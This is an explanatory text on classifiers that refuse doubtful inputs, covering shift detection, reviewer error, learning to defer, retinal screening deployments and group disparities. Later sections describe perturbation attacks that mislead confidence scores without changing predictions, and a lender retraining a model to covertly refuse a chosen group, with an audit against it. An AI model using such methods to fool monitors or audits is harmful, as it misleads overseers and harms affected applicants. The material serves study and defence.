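An operator can check for a shift without labels by tracking how many inputs the system refuses. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a lower bound on coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, for data from the original source. If coverage in a batch of new inputs falls below the bound, the data have probably changed. For a system that normally answers 80% of inputs, a fall to 70% in a batch of 1,000 would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

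This detects only shifts that affect the scores. In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose the threshold accepts 90% of each kind. The refusal rate stays at 10% whatever the mix, even as the selective risk rises from 0.95% to 2.75%. An alarm also doesn't show whether the error rate has changed, or by how much.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, go a step further and estimate the error rate itself. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, needs labelled data only from the original source:

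1. Measure the error rate on the original data, for example 10%.
2. Find the score t that exactly 10% of these inputs fall below.
3. Count how many of the new, unlabelled inputs have a score below t. If it is 25%, the estimated error rate is 25%.

The method assumes only that, when the data change, the share of inputs below t still equals the share that the classifier gets wrong. The inputs below t don't have to be the misclassified ones.

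Garg and colleagues tested it on many datasets, using either the MSP or the negative entropy as the score. For CIFAR, ImageNet, MNIST and a collection of real-world shifts, they report average errors of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The estimates were much worse when the known classes included new varieties, such as breeds of animal that were absent from training. The next table gives average errors in percentage points for the entropy version after temperature scaling, beside the estimate that simply averages the MSP:

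| Dataset and change | Garg and colleagues' method | Average MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Living things, known varieties | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new varieties | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Objects, known varieties | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Objects, new varieties | 18.3 | 29.9 |

The method is clearly better than trusting the average MSP, but an estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points can't support a 5% guarantee. These tests also measure the error rate over all inputs, so for a selective classifier the operator would have to choose t again using only the accepted inputs.

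### Why no repair works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Unlabelled data show which inputs are common, but the same inputs can occur under different relationships between inputs and classes.

The earlier screening test shows the problem. When half of all cases were positive, it flagged half of all people, and 90% of the flags were right. Suppose the system answers "positive" when the test flags someone and refuses otherwise. In the new data, the test flags only 14% of people. There are at least two explanations:

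- The disease has become rarer, and positive and negative cases look the same as before. Only 5% of people now have it, and about 68% of the system's answers are wrong.
- Flagged inputs have become rarer, but a flagged person is as likely to have the disease as before. In this case, 10% of the answers are wrong.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. A correction for changed class frequencies gives the first answer, and a correction for covariate shift gives the second. The operator needs other information to tell which is right, such as how the clinic now selects its patients.

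### Labelling new cases

An operator can label a random sample of new cases and use the binomial bound to reset the threshold, without guessing what kind of shift has occurred. The sample must include cases the system would accept, because the labels reviewers already give to refused cases don't show how often accepted answers are wrong.

Resetting the threshold every week creates the same problem as trying many thresholds, because each check is another chance for the bound to fail. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* provides guarantees that hold at all times as labels arrive, so an operator can update the threshold without correcting separately for each check.

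The new guarantee also assumes that the data distribution does not change after the labelling. If it keeps drifting, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using only the most recent labels or giving older ones less weight. They cite a bound for conformal sets. If the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the current distribution and the one each labelled case came from, a 90% guarantee weakens to no less than 90% minus 2ε. With ε = 0.02, the sets still contain the true class at least 86% of the time.

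In a test on temperature forecasts that included a sudden change in the data, the method used a window of recent cases. It recovered quickly after the change and did better than a version that weighted all past cases equally. But nobody could measure ε for the weather data, so the result had no formal guarantee. The window length was also a judgement, since a shorter window adapts faster but leaves fewer labels to calculate from.

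## What can go wrong once refusals are in use?

A bound on the error rate of accepted answers does not cover the refused cases. Somebody still has to decide those, and that person's mistakes add to the system's total errors.

Suppose a classifier would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered them all. With a reject option, it answers 800 with 32 errors and refuses 200, on which it would have made the other 68. The total then depends on the reviewers:

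| Reviewers' error rate on refused cases | Classifier's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| 34% | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| 40% | 32 | 80 | 112 |

The break-even point is 34% because that is the classifier's error rate on the refused cases (68 out of 200). If reviewers err on 40% of those cases, the hospital would make fewer errors by letting the classifier answer everything. The selective risk is 4% in every row, so the hospital could not detect this problem from that figure alone.

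A reviewer's usual error rate doesn't apply to refused cases, which are harder on average. A radiologist who misreads 5% of all scans may misread a much larger share of the blurred ones, and the blur is also what led the classifier to refuse them. Novel inputs can be easier for a reviewer. For example, anyone can see that an umbrella shown to a clothing classifier is not a garment.

Raising the threshold can lower selective risk but increase the total number of errors. Suppose the next 200 lowest-scoring answers contain 20 errors. If the system refuses those as well, selective risk falls from 4% to 2% (12 errors in 600 answers). But if the reviewers err on 15% of the extra cases, they make 30 errors where the classifier made 20, and the total rises from 62 to 72.

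Thuy and Benoit (2023), in *Explainability Through Uncertainty*, suggest sending the most doubtful cases to an expert until the labelling budget runs out or the remaining answers are accurate enough. They track three measures, which for the example come out as follows:

- The accuracy of the accepted answers is 96%.
- The share of cases in which the system either accepted a right answer or refused a wrong one is 83.6%.
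- The ratio of wrong to right answers is 4.6 times as high among the refused cases as it is overall.

All three measures count only the classifier's errors, so they stay the same whether the reviewers get 15% or 40% of the refused cases wrong. They are a good guide when the reviewer is nearly always right, as when an employee can phone a customer to check a suspicious payment.

### Learning to defer

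A system can account for the reviewer's accuracy case by case, an approach called learning to defer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites several methods from 2019 and 2020 that learn to refuse the cases that experts are more likely to get right.

As in Chow's rule, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier is right. Deferring has an expected cost of (1 − m) + c, where m is the probability that the reviewer would be right on that case and c is the cost of the review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should defer when m − c exceeds p. If m is the same for every case, this is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of d = 1 − m + c.

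The two rules differ when m varies. Suppose c is 0.05 and the classifier has a 70% chance of being right on each of two photographs. One is so blurred that a reviewer would be right only 60% of the time. The other is a sharp picture of a rare disease that a specialist recognizes 95% of the time. Chow's rule with a single penalty makes the same decision for both photographs. Learning to defer lets the classifier answer the blurred one and sends the sharp one to the specialist.

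This can reduce the errors in the table's bad case. Suppose the reviewers' 40% error rate is an average of 10% on one half of the refused cases and 70% on the other, while the classifier would err on 34 cases in each half. If the system defers only the first half, the total is 32 + 10 + 34 = 76 errors, compared with 112 when the reviewers get all 200 cases.

To estimate m, a developer needs the reviewers' answers on a set of cases, along with the true classes. A simple method is to train a second model on this data to predict from the input whether the reviewer will be right. This assumes that future reviewers will perform like the recorded ones. A new reviewer or a longer queue can make the estimates wrong without changing the classifier's outputs.

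### Refusals in eye clinics

Refusals also take up patients' time and make them travel. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using a Google system to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and a specialist could take up to 10 weeks to read a nurse's photographs. The Google system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle return a result in less than 10 minutes.

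The system's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients then had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought that the rejected images showed healthy eyes and that the visits were unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing an image to get it accepted. Editing is also risky because the altered image may no longer resemble the images in the accuracy test.

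Beede's team then arranged for eye specialists to review rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of having the system refer those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some people a needless journey without requiring a new network or threshold, but it took up specialists' time, which was already scarce. Clinics can also take better photographs. The Hospitalist reports from a screening programme at Temple University that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training.

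A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients. The programme referred 31.5% of them for signs of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. As a safety measure, specialists also read every image. This can catch errors among the accepted answers, which a review of only the refused cases would miss, but it doesn't save the specialists any reading.

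An Indian study found that a system can also refuse too rarely. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders judged the images of 50 out of 686 eyes to be unreadable. The AI system rejected only 4 of those 50 and gave a result for the other 46. It rejected none of the 21 eyes in this group that had cataracts (a clouding of the lens). A refusal could have sent these patients to a doctor who would have found the cataract. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a system is good, and an operator has to check which images the system accepts.

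Some patients never reach the reviewer. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review, reports that in Rwanda 51.5% of referred patients attended their appointment when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. If nearly half of the 200 refused cases in the earlier example also missed their appointments, about 100 people would get no diagnosis, although the classifier would have classified 66 of them correctly. An operator has to follow patients up to find out how often this happens. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a pilot in northern India that telephoned patients a month after screening.

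### Showing the score instead of refusing

A system can also show its answer with the score and let a person decide. In the MIT Technology Review article, the eye doctor and computer scientist Michael Abramoff argues that people should discuss sources of uncertainty instead of simply rejecting them. Thuy and Benoit argue that people will rely more readily on a model's other answers if it declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. But a confident error will then get less scrutiny than before.

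Showing reviewers the classifier's answers can reduce or increase errors, depending on which answers they overturn. On the 200 doubtful cases, the classifier is right 132 times and wrong 68 times. If a reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but wrongly overturns 20 of the right answers, 48 errors remain. If the reviewer instead wrongly overturns 50, there are 78 errors, 10 more than the classifier would have made alone.

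If all of these cases have a calibrated score of 0.66, the score can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so the reviewer needs other information, such as the patient's history. An experiment therefore can't establish that showing the score helps by measuring only whether people put more trust in high-scoring answers. It has to count the final errors and compare them with the errors made by the classifier alone and by the person alone.

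### Wider gaps between groups

Refusals can raise average accuracy while making the system less accurate for some groups of people. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which a feature usually accompanies a class, and its absence misleads the network. One task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, and a doctor may not have diagnosed these patients yet.

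For each dataset, the researchers formed groups from each combination of the true class and the misleading feature, and refused the predictions with the lowest MSP. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much worse:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour and the misleading feature is gender, the group's accuracy fell as the system refused more.
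- On the chest X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell to 50%. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Scores from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results, so switching to that score does not solve the problem.

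Jones and colleagues explain the effect by giving each prediction a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. (They call this the margin, but it is not the difference between logits described earlier.) A threshold of 1 removes every prediction between −1 and 1. The remaining accuracy depends on how many predictions lie above 1 and how many lie below −1. The next table works this out for three invented groups whose signed confidences follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

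| Group | Average signed confidence | Accuracy without refusals | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| C | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

Accuracy rises for groups A and B, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. Accuracy falls for group C because most of its very confident predictions are wrong. If 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group C, overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, and an operator who looks only at that figure will think the refusals are working well.

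Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more, and reduces it otherwise. But real distributions can be lopsided. On the X-rays and the bird photographs, the worst group started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell.

The way the classifiers' scores ranked predictions widened the gap between groups beyond what might be unavoidable when one group starts with more errors. To test this, the researchers compared each selective classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads its refusals at random over the groups, separately for right and wrong predictions. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate on the worst group than the imaginary ones.

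One proposed remedy is to change how the network is trained. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Before any refusals, networks trained with group DRO had much more similar accuracies across groups. When the system refused doubtful inputs, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently, though it stayed slightly below the imaginary classifier's on the X-rays and the bird photographs.

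To use group DRO, a developer must know which groups matter and have a group label for every training example. A hospital that has never recorded which patients had chest tubes would first have to label its X-rays.

Some more recent methods set a threshold or guarantee for each group, but the groups depend partly on the true class. Nobody knows that class for a new patient, so the system can't look up the right threshold. As a precaution, Zhou and Wang apply the strictest group's threshold to everyone, which avoids this problem. But it would not help a group like C, whose accuracy falls as the threshold rises. For such a group, the developer has to improve the classifier or send every case that might belong to it to a reviewer. None of these remedies makes coverage equal, and Jones and colleagues leave open what would count as a fair distribution of refusals.

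### Inputs altered to mislead the score

An attacker may also try to make the refusals fail. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that tiny changes to images can lower the scores of right answers and raise the scores of wrong ones without changing any predicted class. These changes can be smaller than those in an ordinary attack, which has to move an image across the boundary between two classes.

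In the earlier example, a fully successful attack would place all 100 errors among the 800 accepted answers. Selective risk would rise from 4% to 12.5%, above the 10% error rate without refusals. The reviewers would receive 200 cases that the classifier had got right, and if they erred on 15% of them, the total would be 130 errors. The classifier's accuracy over all 1,000 cases would still be 90%, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy would not detect the attack.

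Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ImageNet classifiers. With the strongest changes they tried, about 20% of EfficientNet's most confident predictions were wrong. The attack also worked on deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet. The attacker does not need access to the target network's internals, because they can work out the changes on other networks and use the target only to check that the predicted class stays the same.

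The attacker's main obstacle is having to know the true class of each image to choose which scores to raise. This makes the attack hard to carry out on a large scale, but it is easier for someone who submits a few cases and knows their true classes. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only its most confident predictions, and an attacker who wants it to approve applicants who will default.

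Consistency scores detected many altered images in Kalita and Singh's tests, but those attacks changed the predicted class, so the results may not apply to attacks that leave it unchanged. An operator can instead label a random sample of accepted answers and monitor the selective risk. This requires the true classes to become available soon enough to act on. A lender, for example, learns about a default only after it has paid out the loan. Monitoring can also detect a rise in errors, but it can't show whether an attack or an ordinary shift in the data caused it.

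### Refusing chosen people under cover of uncertainty

The operator may use refusals dishonestly. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its model uncertain about those people, then sends them through a long, discouraging review, which a regulator who counts rejections would not notice.

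To show that this is possible, the researchers retrained networks to give nearly even probabilities for a chosen group, with a slight lean towards the true class. The predicted class usually stays the same, so accuracy hardly changes, but the low confidence triggers a refusal. They measured calibration with the ECE and with the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin where the chosen group's scores were meant to fall:

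| Task | Chosen group | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
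| CIFAR-100, in 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

The manipulation leaves a trace because the model is now far more accurate on the chosen group than its confidence implies. The loan model was right about 94% of the chosen applicants, but the retraining pushed its confidence in those answers towards 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit based on this mismatch:

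1. The operator commits to one model by cryptographic means, so that it can't swap in another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases.
3. The operator runs the model on them and gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the results really come from the committed model without revealing its weights.
4. The protocol sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and checks whether the gap in every bin is below an agreed limit.

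Checking each bin matters because the ECE averages over all inputs. Changing the confidence of 1% of the images can alter the ECE by at most 0.02, so most of the rise for the willow trees must have come from other images, perhaps as a side effect of the retraining. A more careful operator might avoid that side effect. Even a single bin can understate the problem. For the loan model, the gap in the affected bin was only 0.11, although the gap for the chosen applicants was about 0.34, presumably because the bin also held applicants about whom the model was genuinely unsure. An auditor with a limit of 0.15 would have passed this model.

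The audit depends on having enough people from the chosen group among the reference cases. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these people, the manipulation became much harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect therefore needs a broad and fairly large set of cases. The proofs take about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds per photograph for the age model, or almost four days for 1,000 photographs. Someone also has to make sure that the operator uses the committed model for real decisions.

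The audit also assumes that an honest model would be well calibrated. Some aren't, such as the pretrained image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove intent, so Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate.

A lender could pass an audit and still be unfair. It could collect very little training data about the people it wants to avoid. Its model would then have lower confidence and lower accuracy for those people, so its confidence could match its accuracy in every bin while it still refused most of them. To notice this, a regulator would have to compare refusal rates between groups and check what happens to people after a refusal.
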